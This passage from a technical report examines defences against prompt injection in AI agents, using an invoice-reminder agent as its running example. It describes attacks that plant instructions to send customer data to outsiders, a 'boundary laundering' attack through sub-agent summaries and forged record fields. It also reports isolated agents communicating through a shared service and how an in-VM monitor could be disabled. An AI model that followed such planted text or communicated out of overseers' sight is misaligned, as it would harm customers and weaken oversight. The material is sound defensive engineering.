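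The loss in task success from using CaMeL is smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because the attacks in AgentDojo are weak by current standards. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% on the original benchmark by using a model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result, and their agent completed 74.1% of tasks. They concluded that the field needs stronger benchmarks. CaMeL's design is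 a stronger argument for it than its score. An attacker might fool a filtering model, but CaMeL's program is already written when the agent reads a note, so nothing in the note can add a line to it.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Output can increase much more when the agent operates a desktop computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that on 17 such tasks, input rose from 1.8 million to 3.0 million tokens and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The privileged model had to write long plans covering many possible states of the screen. The defended agent also had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

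### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it saw a tool's result, and its program didn't include that step. In some other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program didn't check the dates and carried on with the wrong data.

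Suppose a customer's note says, "We paid half in September and are waiting for a corrected invoice for the rest." An ordinary agent could look up the payment, find the correction request and write a sensible reply. CaMeL can do this only if the privileged model wrote a program that covers the case. For routine reminders, the program could send anything unusual to a clerk, which is probably good enough.

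Strict separation isn't good enough for work that consists mainly of reacting to what the agent finds. Hu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, treating the bug reports as untrusted because anyone can file one. GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs with full access to the reports, but none when nothing from the reports could reach the model that edits the code. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks change as they go, likewise found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced task success.

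The hardest case is a request such as "do whatever each customer asks in the note", because it tells the agent to take instructions from untrusted text. The privileged model then has almost nothing trusted to plan from, so the company would have to decide in advance which requests customers may make.

### Twin Agent

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent in July 2026 for tasks that need this kind of adjustment. It also has two sides, but they work in step and the agent can change its plan throughout the task:

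1. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text and the Safe Agent's history. It can't carry out privileged actions.
2. It may write a short hint about what the Safe Agent needs to know for its next action.
3. The surrounding program cuts or blocks any hint that exceeds a limit, which was 100 characters for the software bugs and 200 for AgentDojo.
4. A model that detects prompt injection checks the hint and can block it.
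5. The Safe Agent reads the hint, with a warning not to treat it as an instruction, and chooses the next action.

The limit can be so low because the Explore Agent has information about what the Safe Agent has already seen and needs to supply only what is missing. For the half-paid invoice, it might write, "Customer reports part payment in September. Check payments before reminding." The Safe Agent can then look up the payment, although nobody planned that step.

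A hint of the same length could also ask for the customer list. Twin Agent's security therefore depends on an observation about current models: attacks that work on the strongest ones tend to be long. Hu and colleagues say that they can't offer a formal guarantee. Their main results were:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed without Twin Agent | With Twin Agent | Attacks that succeeded without Twin Agent | With Twin Agent |
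|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

DecodingTrust-Agent covers many kinds of tool use, but Hu and colleagues took 60 tasks from its customer-management and finance suites, where injections succeeded most often. The 3.3% is therefore two successful attacks out of 60. On AgentDojo, task success on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large loss that doesn't show in the average.

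They then attacked the software agent with full knowledge of its design. One part of the attack made the Explore Agent copy a prepared hint word for word every time. The Safe Agent usually ignored the hint or checked it against the code, but it carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded, so chance seems to play a large part. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can file one bug report can usually file several. The researchers also left out attacks that build up over several hints, because testing them would have required too many resources.

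With a limit of 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the ordinary agent. It completes many more tasks than CaMeL but lacks CaMeL's guarantee. The attacks on the software agent involved actions that the task did not call for, such as deleting a file. The invoice agent, however, is supposed to email customers, so a short malicious hint might look more plausible there. The invoice company would still need the template and the recipient check.

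### A separate context for each tool call

CaMeL and Twin Agent both control what the acting model reads. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026) proposes also dividing the context by tool call. Each tool call would have its own context containing only the data it needs, with a defined input and output, just as each process in an operating system has its own memory. The harness could also clean up results before passing them on and label each piece of context with its origin.

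None of the four agents examined in the paper (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) has a deliberate policy of this kind. Some separation happens by accident when the agent replaces old results with a summary, either because the context is full or because the user asks for one. That doesn't protect against an attack, since the summary may preserve the attacker's instruction.

In the invoice task, the harness could open a new context for every note. The model would see one invoice, answer whether the customer disputes the bill, and stop. Even if the note completely fooled the model, the context would contain no other customer's data to leak. But the model would miss connections between invoices. For example, a customer with nine overdue bills might explain on only one of them that all nine are paid.

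This proposal has no implementation or measurements. Withholding data protects it better than labeling it does. A model can't leak a customer list that isn't in its context, but a label saying "customer text" is just more text in that context, and the model may ignore it. Labels protect data reliably only when ordinary code acts on them, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

### When a summary becomes an instruction

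A small context protects the rest of the system only if its output is safe too. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can go wrong even when CaMeL protects every agent. In their setup, an orchestrator delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

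The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs because neither privileged model read the planted text. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the result to the notification agent. That agent treats its caller as its user, so its privileged model read the planted text as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and the email.

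Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted results, some user request will let untrusted text change an agent's plan. They assume that a user can ask an agent to use one call's result in a later call, which is true of most useful agents.

The underlying mistake is to trust a sub-agent's summary more than the material it summarizes. The summary comes from the company's own system and usually reads like a colleague's report, but any sentence in it may have come from the attacker. Willison gave the same warning in 2023 about feeding one model's output into another. The reference design has this problem wherever the agent describes something in its own words, including in build requests to the tool-authoring component.

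Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a solution, multi-CaMeL, which splits each request between agents into a message containing the instruction and a separate set of variables containing everything that came from a tool. For the notification agent, the message might be "Send the provided content to the recipient", with Julie's name and the summary as variables. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter blocks any call whose message depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels.

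On the version of AgentDojo used to test multi-CaMeL, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual agents' defences did so through boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The current interpreter can still miss a dependency when untrusted data affects a value only by deciding which branch runs.

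### Typed fields and free text

Multi-CaMeL hides untrusted values from the model that plans. But that model sometimes needs to know a value, and then the value's type matters. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a quarantined model pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because an attacker can't write a sentence in any of these. The paper also limits the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

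Jacob and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has to consider customer reviews. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A planted review can get a bad product a score of 10, but it can't pass the agent an instruction to buy something else. They report that no injection succeeded in their three case studies, though they exclude attacks that only supply false information.

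For the invoice agent, the choice of fields determines what the note's writer can still do:

| What reaches the agent | Type | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer disputes the bill | Yes or no | Avoid a reminder |
| Reason | Paid, wrong amount, not received or other | Give a false reason |
| Date of the claimed payment | Date | Give a false date |
| The note itself | Free text | Attempt any instruction |

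The company can check the first three against its own records. A specification can give the note in the last row the type "string", but that type accepts any sentence, so checking it doesn't protect against injection.

Choi and colleagues found another problem with records that mix trusted and untrusted fields. An ordinary program always separates the customer's note from the other fields, but a language model reads the whole record as text, so a note that imitates the record's format can pass for another field or a separate record. In tests with six models, this worked in 31 to 43% of cases with JSON, a common format for structured data. The agent stays on its task but acts on false facts, such as the wrong sender for an email.

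This kind of attack gets past defences that look for instructions, because it contains none. In the AgentDojo tests, ordinary injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 0.2% of the time, while forged records succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL without policies still let through 25.0% of the forged records, because they misled the quarantined model. With policies, it let through 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels from some extracted values. Only the strict setting, which also tracks how untrusted data affects which branch runs, stopped every attack. In the invoice program, that could mean treating every reminder as dependent on a customer's note, which helps explain why so few tasks succeed.

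A simpler defence adds a random code to the names of genuine fields to make them harder for an attacker to imitate. It cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks. For the invoice system, it is more reliable to have ordinary code, rather than a model, read any field that affects permission. The policy gate already does this when it looks up an invoice's status and the customer's address in the accounting service.

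### Senders on the event bus

The components of the reference design exchange messages over an event bus. If every component can send every kind of message, an attacker who controls the embedding service can send a false verdict that a tool has passed review. Each component therefore needs its own credential for the bus. The bus should set the sender's name itself and check that the sender is allowed to send that kind of message. Only the reviewer may send verdicts, and only the policy gate may send approvals. A receiver should never rely on a message's text to identify its sender, since any sender can write "from the reviewer" there.

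An authenticated sender doesn't make the content trustworthy. The tool service really did send the invoices, and the planted note really is among them. A message therefore needs to record the sender and the origin of the data separately:

```
sender:   tool-service              (set by the bus)
type:     tool_result
data:     invoice number, amount    origin: accounting record
          note                      origin: customer text
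```

If the agent's model summarises this note and the harness sends the summary to the author, the harness should keep "customer text" as the summary's origin, even though the sender has changed. The harness can't see which words influenced the model, so it has to apply that label by rule to anything the model writes after reading a note. Peters-Gill and colleagues apply the same principle to calls between agents, but leave message queues and shared storage to future work. Their guarantee covers only systems in which each agent has a single caller.

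Components can also communicate without the bus, through any storage that one can write to and another can read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test that July had communicated through a shared service. Shared writable services therefore need boundaries too. In the invoice system, these services include the tool registry, the agent's saved notes and any folder that outlasts a session. Each session should write only to its own area, and anything it leaves for later sessions should keep its origin label. Otherwise, the agent could save a customer's note on Monday and treat it as the company's own instructions on Tuesday.

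## Latency, cost and operational work

The bus, the gate, the sandbox and the reviewer all slow the agent down. Some of the delays are too short for a user to notice, but others nearly double the time a task takes. Somebody also has to keep every component running, which may burden a small company more than the delays do.

### Five kinds of delay

The model's own speed is a useful baseline for judging added latency. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running GPT-5.5, before any safety check.

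Messages between components on one computer take almost no time by comparison. In Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock prototype, a short message took about 31 microseconds (millionths of a second) to go from one virtual machine to another and back, compared with 35 between two ordinary processes. A 256-kilobyte message took 375 microseconds between the virtual machines, compared with 172 between the processes. *AgenTEE* (2026) put an agent and a local model in separate protected virtual machines, and each query took less than 5.15% longer than with two ordinary processes.

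A policy gate made of ordinary code is also fast. *AgentWall* (2026), a gate for agents on a user's own computer, averaged 0.2 milliseconds per decision in a small test. *Sapien* (2026), whose rules take the agent's earlier actions into account, needed less than 1 millisecond per step, but its proxy and logging added 15 to 45 milliseconds.

A check by a model takes much longer. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call, and *SAFETY SENTRY*'s took 1.57 seconds, or 42% of the agent's own time per step. LlamaGuard-3-8B took only 0.15 seconds, but it output "safe" or "unsafe" without a reason that a person could check.

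A builder can avoid most of the delay from model checks by using the model only where rules can't decide. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model check takes 1.2 seconds, but only 3.1% of decisions need one, so the average delay per task is 0.07 seconds instead of 2.4. *Parallax* (2026) handles most legitimate actions with rules in under 1 ms and uses a model for the rest, which takes about 2 seconds.

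Extra model calls can cost little and still take a long time. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds a second model that checks an airline service agent's proposed changes. With GPT-5.4, this added 13 seconds and about one cent per task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it added 45 seconds and less than a cent.

Sandbox start-up time varies most. The times given earlier, from 6 ms for a restricted process to about 250 ms for a Docker container, exclude much of the time spent preparing files and libraries. *SpecBox* (2026) reports a full delay in the range of seconds per tool call. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of total task time, about as much as the model's reasoning.

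A slow start matters most for short jobs. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a cloud virtual machine took over 100 times as long as a hosted sandbox on the lightest tasks, but only 1.9 times as long on heavier ones. The invoice tool makes a single web request, so a slow start could easily take longer than the request.

Suppose the invoice agent searches for a tool, lists the invoices and sends 20 reminders one at a time. This takes 22 model steps, or about 83 seconds at GPT-5.5's measured speed, and 21 tool calls. The measurements above give a rough estimate of what each layer would add:

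| Added layer | Assumed time | Added to the 83 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten messages between components per step | 35 microseconds each | Under 0.01 seconds |
| A rule check on each tool call | 1 ms | 0.02 seconds |
| A proxy on each tool call | 45 ms | 0.9 seconds |
| A new container for each tool call | 250 ms | 5 seconds |
| A guard model on each tool call | 1.57 seconds | 33 seconds |

The assumed times come from different products and computers, so the totals are approximate, but they differ enough to guide a design. The company can add processes and rules without worrying about speed, but it should have a good reason for each extra model it puts in the loop. Writing and reviewing a new tool can take minutes, but the company does this only once per tool.

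### Overhead on whole tasks

Abdollahi and colleagues also timed OpenClaw on 12 complete tasks, six times each, first in one virtual machine and then split across two. Splitting the agent raised the average task time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work, which excludes model calls and web services, rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Users would notice little of this increase because model calls took over 70% of the time in both versions.

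A tamper-resistant log added another 4%, mainly because each new outside connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for the log to record it.

The first version already ran the agent and its supervisor as separate programs, so the 7% overhead comes from adding the second virtual machine, not from splitting up a single process. The measurements also vary by chance. For example, disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with the split because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

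Overhead was much higher in *IsolateGPT* (2024), an early system that also divided the model's work. It gave each app its own process and model session, with a central hub to pass requests between them. Compared with a version that had the same features but no isolation, with both using GPT-4, its overhead was up to 30% for about three-quarters of queries. The overhead grew with the number of apps. Queries that used one app took 39 seconds on average instead of 32, while the two queries that used ten or more took 127 instead of 58. In a sample of the queries, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run.

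The apps themselves ran in a few milliseconds. Almost all the extra time went into planning and retrieving stored information, because each session had to work out its part of the task separately. Models have become faster and cheaper since then, but each additional model context still adds time and cost. For the same reason, CaMeL and Twin Agent use two to three times as many tokens or cost about twice as much.

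### Starting a sandbox only when needed

Splitting an agent can also make it respond sooner. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container in Managed Agents and measured time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first token of the model's response. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

In the old version, every session waited for a container to start, copy a code repository and fetch pending events, even if the task never used the container. Now the model can begin once the harness has read the session log, and the harness starts a container only when the model requests one.

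The time-to-first-token comparison is between two of Anthropic's own designs, both of which use containers. It doesn't compare an isolated agent with one that has no isolation and so never waits for a container. A session that needs a sandbox still waits for it, but the wait now comes after the first token and isn't counted. Anthropic gives no times in seconds and no figures for whole tasks. Separating the harness from the container did make the improvement possible, since a harness inside a container can't run before the container starts.

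The invoice agent would gain less than many of Anthropic's customers because it needs a tool almost immediately, but it could still hide some of the delay. *SpecBox* starts the sandbox the agent will probably need while the model is still writing its request. The invoice system's tool service could similarly start a sandbox as soon as a search returns the invoice tool, but it should withhold the key and customer data until the gate approves the call.

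Starting a sandbox container that goes unused wastes some memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that an idle container used about 50 MB and a busy one about 200 MB, so even a small server could keep a few ready.

### A log that slows down and loses records

Other delays appear only after weeks of use. In Jing's four-role study, most of the gate's delay on short commands came from starting its process, which he could avoid by leaving it running. The gate uses no tokens, while the language models he tested for comparison cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

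Jing first measured a delay of 4 to 6 ms with an empty log. His system searches the log to verify approvals, and the first version read the whole file each time. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 ms and the oldest took 676 ms. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches that size within a month or two.

He then changed the search to start at the end of the file and stop when it found the record. Finding the newest record now took 0.83 ms, and finding the oldest took 228 ms. In a longer test with a mixed workload, looking up very old approvals became about 30% slower, and an attacker could exploit this by citing them repeatedly.

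Some of the slowdown came from Jing's test program, which was also reading the whole log. In day-long runs, each additional 10,000 log lines added 50 ms before the fix and 25 ms after it. In a six-hour run with a corrected test program, the increase was 4.6 ms per 10,000 lines.

Lost records are a more serious problem than slow searches. When two programs wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% disappeared. Jing fixed this with a lock that lets only one program write at a time and a rule that forces each record onto the disk. No records disappeared in later tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

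The company should accept the slower writes. Jing's system checks the log to see whether an agent has already used an approval, so losing that record could presumably let the agent reuse the approval. All these figures come from one Windows computer and a plain text file. A standard database would probably avoid both problems, because it can index records and handle several writers.

### When a new tool pays for itself

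A registered tool takes longer to create than throwaway code but less time per use. As an invented example, suppose a tool takes 120 seconds to build and review and 2 seconds per use, while writing and running throwaway code takes 30 seconds per use. After *n* uses, the registered tool has taken 120 + 2*n* seconds and the throwaway code 30*n*. These are equal when *n* = 120 / 28, or about 4.3, so the registered tool has taken less total time from the fifth use onward.

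| Uses | Throwaway code | Registered tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 122 seconds |
| 4 | 120 seconds | 128 seconds |
| 5 | 150 seconds | 130 seconds |
| 20 | 600 seconds | 160 seconds |

The result depends heavily on how much work goes into the review. If a person also spends ten minutes reviewing the tool, it doesn't save time overall until its 26th use. More uses are also needed to break even when some tools are never reused. Suppose the agent builds four tools under the original assumptions and uses three of them only once. Each of the three wastes 92 seconds, so the fourth has to reach its 15th use before the four together save time.

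This supports waiting until a task has recurred several times before building a tool for it, as Cai and colleagues' system did. But the agent in the reference design can't run throwaway code in the meantime. The company could give it a sandbox with no keys or network access for such code, or have a person do the task the first few times.

The same calculation applies to policies. *Sapien* has a model write a new set of rules for every task. Writing them took an average of 148 seconds on a benchmark of long tasks and 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo's shorter tasks. The invoice company sends reminders every week, so it can write its rules once and reuse them.

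### More services to maintain

The full design has about ten services, including a gate, an executor, a credential broker and a log. Red Hat's blueprint lists 13 component roles, and several of the products that can fill them are early versions whose interfaces may still change. The blueprint also says that writing sandbox policies becomes complex with many agents, and that estimating the cost of a long-running agent requires data from real workloads.

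Each service needs security updates, and an update to one can break another. For example, a new version of the reminder tool might rename its input from `invoice` to `invoice_number`. The gate would find no invoice to check and refuse every reminder until somebody updated its rules. So the company has to test and release related changes together, or have the gate support both versions for a while.

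In a split system, some components can also fail while others keep running, which is dangerous if the failed component was a safeguard. GitLab runs coding agents in a sandbox, but if a job lacks permission to create one, the agent runs without it, with only a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab can't guarantee this for projects that supply their own container image.

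The invoice system needs a rule for each such failure. If the gate or the log is down, the executor should refuse every call. If the embedding service is down, the agent should get an error rather than an empty list, because an empty list may lead it to conclude that no invoice tool exists and ask the author to build another.

#### Following one request

When each component keeps its own log, an engineer who wants to know why a customer got no reminder may have to check several. The harness can make this easier by giving each user request a random identifier, which every component copies into its messages and log entries. The engineer can then collect all the entries for that request and find the last component that handled it.

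Red Hat recommends OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such traces, but notes that its conventions for AI systems are still changing. Logging whole messages would put every customer's note in the trace store, and an agent that later reads the logs to investigate a fault could follow the attacker's instructions. It is safer to record only the type, origin and outcome of each message and keep the contents elsewhere.

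#### Monitoring a virtual machine

According to Anthropic, a company's security software can't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, which shows up only as a single process. If a tampered library started searching the agent's files, the company's security team might see only that the virtual machine was using more of the processor than usual.

The company could install a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an attacker with full control of the machine could switch it off or falsify its reports. Logs from the gate and the proxy are more reliable because both run outside the machine. They would show a connection to a strange address, but not a search through files that never left the machine. Anthropic advises builders to discuss this with their security teams early.

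#### People's time

A gate that sends too many actions to people for approval gives them another daily task. Mehta and Agarwal write that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". If a clerk has to approve 20 reminders individually, the agent saves little more than the typing. The clerk could instead approve the whole list of invoices at once, provided the gate then allows reminders only for those invoices.

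### The case for one well-sandboxed process

A small company with one agent, two tools and perhaps one person looking after its computers could reasonably object that most of this is out of proportion. Splitting the agent into ten services may well make it less safe if the company would keep one service updated but not ten.

Some of the evidence supports this view. The sandbox produced the largest reduction in successful attacks that Jing could trace to a single mechanism. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held while its own custom components failed. A small company's custom gate and broker would get much less testing. Wang and Zheng argue that containers and virtual machines are excessive for a script that runs for 50 ms, and their restricted process provides file and network rules without them.

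Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, also argues for simplicity. It points out that an agent with one job usually calls tools that are ordinary web services, which a company can secure with its existing policies and practices. But this argument depends on the tools being separate from the harness, so it supports having fewer specialised components, not putting everything in one process.

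The objection is weakest on credentials. A sandbox around the whole agent has to allow connections to the accounting and mail services, and the agent's code inside it can read both keys. If the agent follows the planted note, it can email the accounting key through the permitted mail service. The company also can't enforce its reminder template, because code with the mail key can send any message.

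### Three builds for the invoice agent

The company could choose among three designs. In the first, the harness, the tools and the keys share one sandboxed process. The second moves the keys to a broker outside the sandbox, along with the short program that fills in the reminder template. The third is the full split, with an author, a reviewer and a policy gate.

| Build | Threats removed | What an attacker may still do | Work added |
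|---|---|---|---|
| One sandboxed process | Reading or changing the computer's other files, changing the agent's settings and contacting unlisted addresses | Steal the keys; email customer data to anyone | One list of permitted files and addresses; one program to patch |
| Sandbox and broker | The above, plus theft of the keys and, with the template, free-form email | Suppress a reminder; leave instructions in saved files | A second service, a vault, a certificate and rules for each connection |
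| Full split | The above, plus running unreviewed code, and one tool's library reaching another tool's key | Suppress a reminder; exploit a flaw the reviewer missed | About eight more services, review queues, search tests and tracing |

The first build is quick to set up. It covers the three mandatory controls in NVIDIA's guidance and blocks reads outside the workspace, which NVIDIA recommends but doesn't require. It suits an agent whose keys can do little harm, such as one that reads a public price list. The invoice agent's keys give access to customers' debts and the company's mail, so this build leaves too much exposed to an attacker.

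The second build removes the most serious remaining threats for a modest amount of work. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that runs on the same machine as the sandbox and needs a few lines of code from a developer for each address that requires a secret. Without a proxy, the company would have to put tokens in the sandbox and keep replacing them before they expire. A ready-made broker is usually safer than a home-made one, but it still needs careful rules. If it accepts any request to the mail service, an attacker can't get the key but can still email the customer list. If the broker fails, every tool that needs a key also stops working.

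The agent could still write and run code in this sandbox, for example to read an unusual export file. That code would have no keys and could reach outside systems only through the broker. The company should delete the sandbox's files after each session so that an attacker's instructions don't carry over to the next one.

The second build is the best choice for the invoice agent. The full split gives the most protection against tools the agent writes for itself, but this company needs only two tools, which a developer can write once and a colleague can review. Both tool descriptions fit easily in the model's context, so the agent doesn't need an embedding service either.

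The full split makes more sense when agents regularly need new tools that use real credentials, or when several teams or customers share a registry. A provider in that position can spread the cost of ten services over many users, and an unsafe tool would affect more of them. If the invoice company's staff began asking for new tools every week, it could add an author and a reviewer, and would still need its existing sandbox and broker.
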